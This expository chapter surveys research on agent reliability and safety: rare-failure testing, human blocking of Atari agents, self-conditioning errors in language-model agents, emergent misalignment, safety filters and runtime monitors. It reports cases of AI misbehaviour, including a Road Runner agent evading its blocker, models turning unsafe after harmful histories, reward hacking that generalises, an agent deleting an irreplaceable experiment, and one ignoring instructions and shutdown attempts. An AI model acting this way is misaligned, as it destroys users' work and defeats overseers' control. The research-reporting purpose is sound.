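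If $n$ test runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 10,000 clean runs, that limit is about one failure in 3,300 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

The rule applies only to the conditions of the test. The failure rate is an average over situations,

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs and $f(x)$ is the probability of failing in it. Suppose a car always crashes in thick fog and never otherwise, and one test drive in 10,000 has thick fog. Its failure rate in testing is one in 10,000. On a coast where one drive in 20 has thick fog, it is one in 20, though nothing about the car has changed. The rule also lapses if engineers retrain the policy after the test.

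Even under unchanged conditions, a test run may show no crash only because it stops too soon. For example, the run might end after the car has entered a dead end but before it hits anything.

When failures are rare, random testing can take more runs than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. At that rate, testers would need about 330,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

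The testers searched for failures more efficiently by using records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting position, then ran the agent from the positions where the predicted chance was highest. Across five agents, the median number of runs needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. In a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, the number needed to find a collision dropped from 1,000 to 5.

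Such a search can also estimate how often failures occur in normal use. If testers choose a starting position 100 times as often as it normally occurs, they count each failure from it as one hundredth of a failure, so they need to know how often each starting position occurs in normal use. The search also works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. It could miss a weakness that appears late in training.

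### A person who can veto each action

Another safeguard is to have a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training, which lasted 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

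The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

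The agents still learned to play well with blocking. But even the reduced rate in Road Runner means about 100 deaths per million frames.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were free to cause them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to fall to zero. In Space Invaders, the algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than an ordinary reward.

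Tests in Pong suggested that forgetting was responsible. While the agent continued to learn, it attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per game. Making it always choose its most probable action did not help, as the rate was then 0.079. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.003, and to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action. The blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

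In Road Runner, the agent also found a way around an early version of the blocker. Dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker had probably been trained on few images like this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

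All three catastrophes are easier to block because the agent can avoid each of them at the last moment, for example by moving the Pong paddle up just before it reaches the bottom. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes "locally avoidable" and chose only this kind, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. They note that losing a point in Pong is different, because it is often too late to stop the ball just before it passes the paddle, and the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

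An overseer who waited until the car was about to hit the wall would step in too late. In less familiar tasks, the overseer may not know how far ahead to look. Massiani and colleagues point out that any attempt to guarantee safety by prediction faces this difficulty. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adds that agents on long tasks can drift into unsafe conditions gradually, which makes it hard to intervene in time.

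Human oversight also takes longer when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

$$\text{time per observation}\times\frac{\text{observations}}{\text{catastrophes}}\times\text{catastrophes needed}$$

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 involved an attempted catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

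Recent work tries to reduce this burden. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems for training robots with human help still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper's system trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, which treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward, so the learner is warned when the operator becomes concerned, which can be well before any accident.

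## Language-model agents over many steps

A language model that uses tools is also a policy. Software around the model carries out its commands and adds the results to the text it receives next. The policy's input is therefore the text so far, which contains the user's request, the model's earlier messages and commands, and the output of each command. Its action is the next message or command. For an agent that works in a computer terminal, Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, write this history as

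$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the terminal's output at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible action after that history. The full state also includes every file on the computer and every message the agent has sent, but the history covers these only as far as the agent's commands have displayed them.

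Developers often train such agents by supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on recorded runs, usually from a stronger model (the teacher). This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. In training, the model receives the teacher's history at every step, but in use it receives its own. An agent's mistake stays in its input as text until the software removes it, whereas a car's camera image looks normal again once the car has corrected a steering error and returned to its lane.

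*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) addresses this problem in small models that operate a web browser. A teacher model found the first mistake in each of a small model's failed runs and rewrote the small model's responses from that step on. As in DAgger, the corrections apply to states the learner reached itself. But DAgger corrects only the action, and these agents also write plans and notes that become part of their later input. Correcting only the click would leave the faulty plan in place, so the teacher rewrote the plan and notes too. On a benchmark of web tasks, the method scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than behaviour cloning and several other methods.

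### When a model's own errors are in its input

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model makes more errors when its input contains earlier ones. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure meant the model had carried out a known procedure incorrectly.

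If a model got each step right with constant probability $p$, its chance of a perfect run would fall to one half after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. This is 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect run within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. A constant accuracy of about 95% would produce the same result, but the models' accuracy was not constant and fell as the run went on.

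Part of the fall could come from the length of the input alone. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer inputs lowered performance even when the extra text was blank space. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

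With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. When the history contained more errors, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text with many errors is likely to contain more. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples to follow.

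Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better. The Qwen3 versions kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less likely to continue a pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

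Two other remedies had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context space. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input helped considerably. That method suits a running total because the latest value contains everything the model needs, but a programming agent may need a file it opened 200 steps ago.

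The addition task is artificial, and the result for reasoning models comes from one model family. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

### Harmful choices in the history

Earlier actions can affect a model's choices as well as its arithmetic. For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios in fields such as health care, finance and research. Each included a history of three harmful actions that the agent had supposedly taken. The model then chose its next action from two safe and two unsafe options. He tested 17 models, once with neutral instructions and once with an added sentence telling them to stay consistent with their past behaviour.

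When the earlier actions were harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action under neutral instructions, but chose one in 91–98% of scenarios with the added sentence. The sentence had little effect when all the earlier actions were safe, with no model choosing an unsafe action more than 8% of the time.

For some other models, the history of harmful actions alone may have been enough to produce unsafe choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe action in 76% of scenarios under neutral instructions. That rate partly reflects a preference for certain positions in the list of options, because it fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered them. Models also differed in how much harmful history it took to change their choices. With the consistency instruction and one harmful action in the history, the unsafe rate was 100% for Gemini, 44% for Sonnet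 4.6 and at most 3% for GPT-5.5. With two harmful actions, the rate rose to 98% for Sonnet and 76% for GPT-5.5.

The smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less affected, perhaps because larger models are better at continuing a pattern in their input. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose unsafe actions in 14% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%. Larger size did not protect models from their own errors in the addition task either.

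These results do not show whether reasoning would help, because Rodríguez Salgado switched it off wherever he could. The models only named actions and did not carry them out, and the histories were short summaries he wrote himself. Some percentages are also unstable. Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions in 91% of scenarios in the main test but in about 70% when a second experiment repeated the same condition.

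### Errors and recovery in real runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 recorded runs of agents that repaired software, operated computers through a terminal or analysed biological data. They had a label for every step of the software and terminal runs. A step counted as wrong if it was a mistake given the evidence available at the time and led the task away from a solution.

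| Task | Next step wrong after a correct step (%) | Next step wrong after a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0 | 40.4 |
| Computer use | 5.3 | 58.1 |

The table doesn't show that one error causes the next. Suppose that 95% of runs are easy, with an error rate of 1% per step, and the other 5% are hard, with an error rate of 50%. Suppose also that no step affects the next. The error rate would then be 2.3% after a correct step and 37% after a wrong one, because most wrong steps occur in hard runs. These invented figures are close to the real ones for software repair. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, because they changed the errors in the history and kept the task the same.

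After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. In software repair the figure was 72%, although the agents' reasoning did not identify the mistake in 76% of cases. Failing tests and error messages exposed the problem, and passing tests confirmed the repair. In computer use, agents usually detected their mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks, because the system gave them less information about whether a correction had worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

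*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also finds that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. It describes a comparison in which a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%. The strongest model made far fewer errors, and they may have been harder to find.

### How much of a long run to imitate

Training on longer runs might help agents recover from mistakes, since recovery tends to come late in a run. Dang and colleagues tested this by training a model of eight billion parameters on 59,407 terminal runs by a stronger model. They trained four versions, each on runs cut off after a different number of tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). Each version then attempted every task in a benchmark of terminal work eight times.

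| Tokens kept per run | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after a failure along the way | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 22 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 51 |

Performance improved up to about 12,000 tokens. Beyond that, the agent solved three fewer tasks and took more steps in its successful runs, and training took 43% longer. Dang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which short extracts leave out the later stages of the work, but longer ones include histories from those stages, which vary so much that a model has difficulty learning from a limited number of them.

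They also conclude that longer training examples strengthen recovery. The table supports this only weakly, because successes after a failure rose roughly in proportion to all successes. They made up 78% of successes in the first row and 74–75% in the others.

A two-stage method worked better than any single cut-off. Dang and colleagues first trained on 8,192 tokens per run, then continued with up to 16,384 tokens from selected runs. Selecting the 75% of runs whose later parts already had the highest probability under the model gave 126 successful attempts. When only half the runs were selected, the half with the most probable later parts gave 122 successes and the half with the least probable gave 120, so much of the gain may have come from training in two stages rather than from the choice of runs. Selecting half the runs also cut total training time to 39 hours, from 51 hours for training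 on up to 16,384 tokens of every run.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as giving harmful advice or claiming that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

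Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the requests said the code was for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and rarely otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem.

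This is a case of underspecification, because the training examples fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal and a model that acts against its users in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In some of the models, up to 40% of answers were misaligned.

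*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning strengthened patterns of activity inside the model that normally accompany text about morally dubious characters. Directly strengthening the most important of these patterns made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behaviour. The paper's explanation is that the model already represents a general kind of bad character, and strengthening that may be easier than learning an isolated bad habit.

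*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying case for agents. A model that learned to cheat on automatic tests of its code also became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but some misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

### Safety training that lasted

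Later training does not always undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 144 simulated tasks. Most of the requests were legitimate but left out something important. In one, a user asked the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Before safety training, one of the models guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user which dose to enter.

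Plaut trained the models by showing them pairs of runs and making the better run in each pair more probable. In the first stage, "better" meant safer, and in the second it meant more helpful, with no credit for safety. He then measured what fraction of the safety gain was left:

$$\frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here each $S$ is an average safety score between 0 and 3. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.5, safety training alone 2.5, and safety followed by helpfulness 2.34, the fraction would be 0.84. Plaut found this same fraction on average, meaning that 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training.

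Gains in helpfulness were much less durable. When he trained for helpfulness first, the later safety training removed nearly all of them. Across all the training schemes, safer models tended to be less helpful, even though the training data included runs that were both safe and helpful. A model that always asks before acting is safe, but its user may have to do much of the work.

Plaut's result is compatible with the findings on emergent misalignment, because his second stage rewarded completing ordinary requests, while Betley and colleagues trained on examples of concealed harm. Plaut tested only small models, one training method and one benchmark. He has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was too weak to change much. If it was, the 84% is little evidence of how well safety training would survive a developer's full training programme.

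### Acceptable commands that add up to harm

An agent can cause harm even when each of its commands looks reasonable. Suppose an agent copies a folder of results to a temporary directory, deletes the original to free disk space, and later empties the temporary directory. The third command deletes the only remaining copy, but a check of that command alone would find routine cleanup. If the user needs the results a week later, the agent will have left the viable set several days before anyone notices a problem.

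Rahman and colleagues found a similar case in their recorded runs. An agent ran out of disk space while building a software project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the job, which the benchmark counted as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. Their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions in all, none of them necessary for the task and three quarters of them irreversible. The number is approximate because the two language models that judged the actions often disagreed.

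People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Dai, Ji and colleagues (*Reassembling Distributed Risk*, 2026) studied attacks that spread a harmful goal over several plausible requests, so that the goal is apparent only from the whole interaction. Roughly 20–34% of attacks succeeded against the strongest existing defence they tested, compared with less than 8% against their own defence, which condenses the whole history before each action.

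Agents also have trouble foreseeing distant consequences when nobody is attacking them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that models were less accurate at choosing between courses of action when the consequences came later in the work. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely helped, changing accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from its past errors without helping it predict what its next action will lead to. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) likewise finds that agents choosing one step at a time made short-sighted early choices and rarely recovered, while agents that explicitly explored possible futures recovered much more consistently.

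Whether an agent can undo an action often depends on other people. It can restore a deleted file only if another copy exists. It may recover a payment if the bank or the recipient cooperates. If it publishes a document, others may copy it before the agent takes it down. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, contrast such actions with a chatbot's harmful sentence, which a filter can stop before it reaches anyone.

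Li and colleagues also describe how an agent can lose a safety instruction during normal operation. When the history grows too long for the model, the software replaces part of it with a summary, which may omit an instruction such as to ask before acting. They cite a 2026 account of an agent that lost safety instructions this way, then took destructive actions against the user's explicit instructions and continued despite attempts to shut it down. The user had not changed the instructions, but the policy acts on the text it receives, which no longer included them.

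### Rereading, testing and undoing

Unlike a car at 30 m/s, an agent that works with text and code can stop for any length of time, reread a file, run a test and go back to a saved version. A wrong edit to a program often adds only a few steps, so the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, which assumes that a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, is usually far too high.

By the formula for perfect runs, recovery can greatly increase the number of steps an agent completes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If it detects and repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 contains a lasting error, and it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. This assumes that repairs take no extra steps and that the error rate stays constant, which it would not under self-conditioning.

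The tasks that agents can complete have quickly become longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the January figures, the length doubled every 89 days from 2024 on, but METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

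According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growth mainly to better reliability and error recovery. This is strong evidence against the idea that small errors must soon make any long task fail. But a time horizon measures whether the agent completed the task, so it can miss harm such as the deletion of the experiment by an agent that had completed its task.

Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to do something irreversible. If one step in 10,000 causes permanent harm, the chance of such harm is about 1% in a run of 100 steps and 18% in a run of 2,000. A later test may reveal the loss, but a backup helps only if the agent made it before the harmful step.

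## Checking actions against what can still be recovered

A driving policy can't restore the road to an earlier state after it acts, but a safety filter can check each action beforehand. The filter is a separate software component between the policy and the machine, and it replaces any action that would leave no tested way of staying safe.

### One step of a safety filter

Take the car that approaches a wall at 30 m/s, chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 8 m/s². Its backup controller, the simple program that takes over in an emergency, brakes fully until the car stands still. At each step:

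1. The policy proposes an action, such as "keep speed".
2. A model predicts the next state. Here the car would be 3 m closer to the wall and still at 30 m/s.
3. The filter simulates the backup controller from that predicted state and tests whether the car would stop before the wall.
4. If it would, the car carries out the policy's action. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

Suppose the wall is 62 m away. Keeping speed for one step leaves 59 m, and the car needs 56.25 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. At the next step, keeping speed would leave 56 m, which is 0.25 m too little. The filter rejects the action, and the car brakes from 59 m and stops 2.75 m short of the wall.

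The filter can rely on braking at 59 m because it tested that manoeuvre one step earlier. It accepts an action only after checking that the car can still brake safely afterwards, and if it rejects an action, it uses the braking manoeuvre it tested at the previous step. The car therefore never hits the wall, as long as braking works from the starting state, the model is right, and the manoeuvre ends somewhere the car can remain.

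The filter treats as safe only the states from which this backup controller succeeds. These states are all in the viable set, but they may make up only a small part of it. A backup controller that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 m to stop, so the filter would reject "keep speed" about 56 m earlier than necessary.

### Calculating the whole safe set in advance

Reachability analysis does not depend on one backup manoeuvre. It works out, for every state, how well the best possible controller could do. Let $m(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, which for the car is the distance to the wall, negative once the car has passed it. The value of a state is the smallest margin over the rest of the run, under the actions that make this smallest margin as large as possible:

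$$V(x) = \max_{\text{actions}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ m(x_t)$$

For the car, $V$ is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, $d - v^2/2b$. At 30 m/s, $V$ is 5.75 m when the wall is 62 m away and −16.25 m when it is 40 m away. The viable set is the set of states where $V \ge 0$. A filter that uses $V$ can let the policy act until the next action would make $V$ negative, so it intervenes as little as any safe filter can.

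For most machines, software has to calculate $V$ on a grid. Wabersich and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. The calculation used two state variables and a grid of 101 by 201 points, and took about a minute on a laptop. Six variables at the same resolution would take almost 800 years if the time grew in proportion to the number of points. Engineers can split a system into smaller parts or approximate $V$ with a neural network, but an approximation error can give a dead end a positive value.

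The rules allowed the pendulum to lean up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) either way. But the motor could apply only 3 newton-metres, too little to hold it still beyond 0.15 radians, so a pendulum at rest beyond that angle would fall past the limit whatever the motor did.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function replaces the grid with a formula. Engineers look for a function $h$ that is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it, and the filter then allows only actions that satisfy

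$$h(\text{next state}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{state}), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step. After $t$ steps it is at least $(1-\gamma)^t$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition requires only that the next state be safe.

For the car, $h = d - v^2/2b$ works. Each step at 30 m/s uses up 3 m of margin. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter accepts "keep speed" until the wall is 59.25 m away. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it accepts it only while the margin is at least 30 m, at a distance of 86.25 m or more. Any closer, and the car must start to slow down. At 71.25 m the margin is 15 m and may shrink by 1.5 m, which requires braking at about 4 m/s², half of what the brakes can do. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes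 this gradual slowing near the boundary as a braking mechanism. A filter that acts only at the boundary would switch straight from no braking to full braking.

The guarantee holds only if every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Setting $h$ to distance alone does not meet this requirement. With $h = d$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the filter would let the car keep its speed until the wall was 30 m away. At the next step, even full braking would reduce the distance by more than a tenth, so no action would satisfy the condition. By then the car could no longer stop in time and would hit the wall at about 20 m/s.

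Once engineers have a valid $h$, the filter needs only a small optimisation at each step to find the permitted action closest to the policy's. This suits machines with many state variables, and Wabersich and colleagues list uses on walking robots, drones and a lorry. Finding $h$ is hard, and they call it an open research question when the machine's controls have limits. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* that the optimisation may be too slow to run in real time if a large neural network represents $h$ or the machine's dynamics are complicated. They instead learn a function of both state and action, with a shape that keeps the optimisation simple. To absorb learning errors, they train it on stricter limits than the machine has to obey, and their safety guarantee holds only if the remaining error is small enough.

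### Planning an escape at every step

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins with the policy's proposal, breaks no limit, and ends within $N$ steps in a small set of states known to be safe to stay in. It does this without calculating a grid or formula for the full safe set. If it finds such a sequence, the proposal passes. Otherwise, the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that can begin a sequence meeting the other two conditions. The machine carries out only the first action, and the filter searches again from the new state. If a search fails, the machine can follow the rest of the previous step's plan.

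This avoids the growth of a grid, but the optimisation must finish before the next action is due, and it gets harder with more variables and longer plans. With shorter plans, the filter can certify fewer states. For example, a car that needs 3.75 seconds to stop from 30 m/s can stop within two seconds only from 16 m/s or less. If the only known safe states are those in which the car stands still, a filter that plans two seconds ahead can't certify any higher speed, even on an empty road.

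Wabersich and colleagues tested all three kinds of filter on their pendulum with a controller that ignored the limits and commanded full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. Every filter kept the pendulum safe. The reachability filter protected a large set of states but made the torque jump, while the barrier function gave smooth control but protected a noticeably smaller set. The predictive filter with 20 planning steps did well on both set size and smoothness, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation. With two steps, it overrode the controller more than any of the other filters did.

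An ideal filter, calculated using all the controller's future demands, overrode the controller only during roughly the first two seconds. Real filters can't do this because they have no access to what the policy will propose next.

### A wrong model or a missing danger

All these guarantees depend on the model being accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 8, so it needs 75 m to stop. The filter in the first example still doesn't brake until the wall is 59 m away, and the car hits it at about 50 km/h. The reachability filter also brakes too late if its grid was computed with 8 m/s². The predictive filter replans from each new measurement, but by the time the measurements show the weaker braking, the car may no longer be able to avoid the wall. A barrier function with a small $\gamma$ brakes earlier, which leaves some room for error, but whether that is enough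 depends on how wrong the model is.

Engineers can instead plan for the worst braking they expect, as in the icy-road example, at the price of earlier interventions on dry roads.

Learning the model from data does not remove the problem. *From Learning to Safety* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors in a learned model and errors in a learned safety function compound. It proposes learning which actions are safe in each state directly from recorded transitions, so the filter needs no separate model while it runs. That leaves one source of error instead of two, but the recordings still have to cover the states in which the filter must decide.

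An error in the failure set is harder to notice. A filter that guards only against hitting walls will pass an action that runs someone over, even if its model is correct and its proof is valid. A filter that also guards against hitting people will still pass the action if the cameras missed the person, because it works from the estimated state.

Specifying the failure set is harder still for a language model. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to generative AI and gives a hypothetical dialogue in which the filter changes the assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To do that, the filter would have to predict what the user will do with the advice, and someone would have to define a damaged bowl or a burn as a failure. For a car near a wall, a formula can both predict the car's motion and define what counts as a failure.

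### What a cautious backup test costs

A filter can also be too strict. It may reject a safe action because its backup manoeuvre would fail at that moment, even though the policy's own course is clear. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, measured this effect in simulation with three filters that all rely on the same backup controller:

- Model predictive shielding follows the procedure at the start of this section. It tests the backup after one step of the policy's control.
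- Gatekeeper tests many possible switching times and lets the policy continue if the backup would work after any of them, provided the policy's own path is safe until then.
- The backup barrier function applies a barrier condition to the predicted backup manoeuvre and adjusts the policy's action to satisfy it.

In the first task, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot into a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and its backup controller moved it across a lane of traffic into an empty one. The figures are averages over five random starts.

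| Filter | Policy in control, hallway (%) | Robot reached its goal | Policy in control, motorway (%) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8 | No | 60.8 | 10–28 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3 | No | 67.5 | 1–3 |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5 | Yes | 100 | 4–11 |

With the first two filters, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. On the motorway, the same filters made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. Gatekeeper looked up to ten seconds ahead in the hallway, so it could verify that the robot had time to reach the goal between two passes of the obstacle. Testing the switching times in parallel cut its computing time to 1–3 milliseconds.

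This is good evidence that the design of the test matters as much as the backup controller. It is weaker evidence about safety on real roads, because the filters had an accurate model and the table measures how often the policy kept control, not how many crashes the filters prevented when the model was wrong. One member of the team helped develop gatekeeper, and both tasks involve the weakness that gatekeeper addresses. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding when its search is too short.

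### Watching the policy for signs of failure

When a robot arm folds clothes from camera images, there is no simple equation for its next state, and nobody has a list of the states it can't recover from. Runtime failure detection monitors the policy's behaviour instead. Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel for policies that predict several actions at a time and may perform a task in different ways.

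The first part of Sentinel checks for erratic behaviour. Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions, the robot carries out eight, and the policy then predicts 16 more. The last eight actions of the first prediction and the first eight of the second cover the same moments. If the first prediction has the arm pass an obstacle on the left and the second has it pass on the right, the arm may hit the obstacle. Sentinel compares the two distributions of possible actions for those moments and raises an alarm if they differ too much over the run.

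A robot can also fail consistently, for example by standing still. The second part of Sentinel therefore passes video of the run to a vision-language model, which answers questions about whether the task is progressing. This check is slower, but a stalled robot usually needs less urgent attention than an erratic one.

Agia reports that the two parts together detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks, without learning from any examples of failure. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that always raised an alarm would detect 100% of failures. Agia therefore also measures how often successful runs pass without an alarm, and uses successful runs to set the alarm threshold. One simple rule sets the threshold at the highest score in $M$ successful runs. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a $1/(M+1)$ chance of exceeding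 it, or about 2% for 50 runs. This limit no longer applies under new conditions.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs, and a monitor detects 97% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs there would be 97 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Each false alarm would trigger the fallback when nothing was wrong, so the fallback's own risks matter.

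Agia counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point in the failed run, and records the time of the alarm separately. An alarm just before a cup hits the floor would therefore count towards the 97%, even though it would come too late to save the cup. A policy can also be consistent and make steady progress while heading for a dead end, like the car that takes the blind bend at its usual speed. In that case, neither part of the monitor would be expected to raise an alarm.

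### Asking for help before acting

A policy in an unfamiliar state can also let someone else decide. DAgger collects the expert's answers after the learner has made its mistakes, and the overseers of the Atari agents had to watch every frame. An agent that requests help when it needs it could avoid both the mistakes and the constant supervision.

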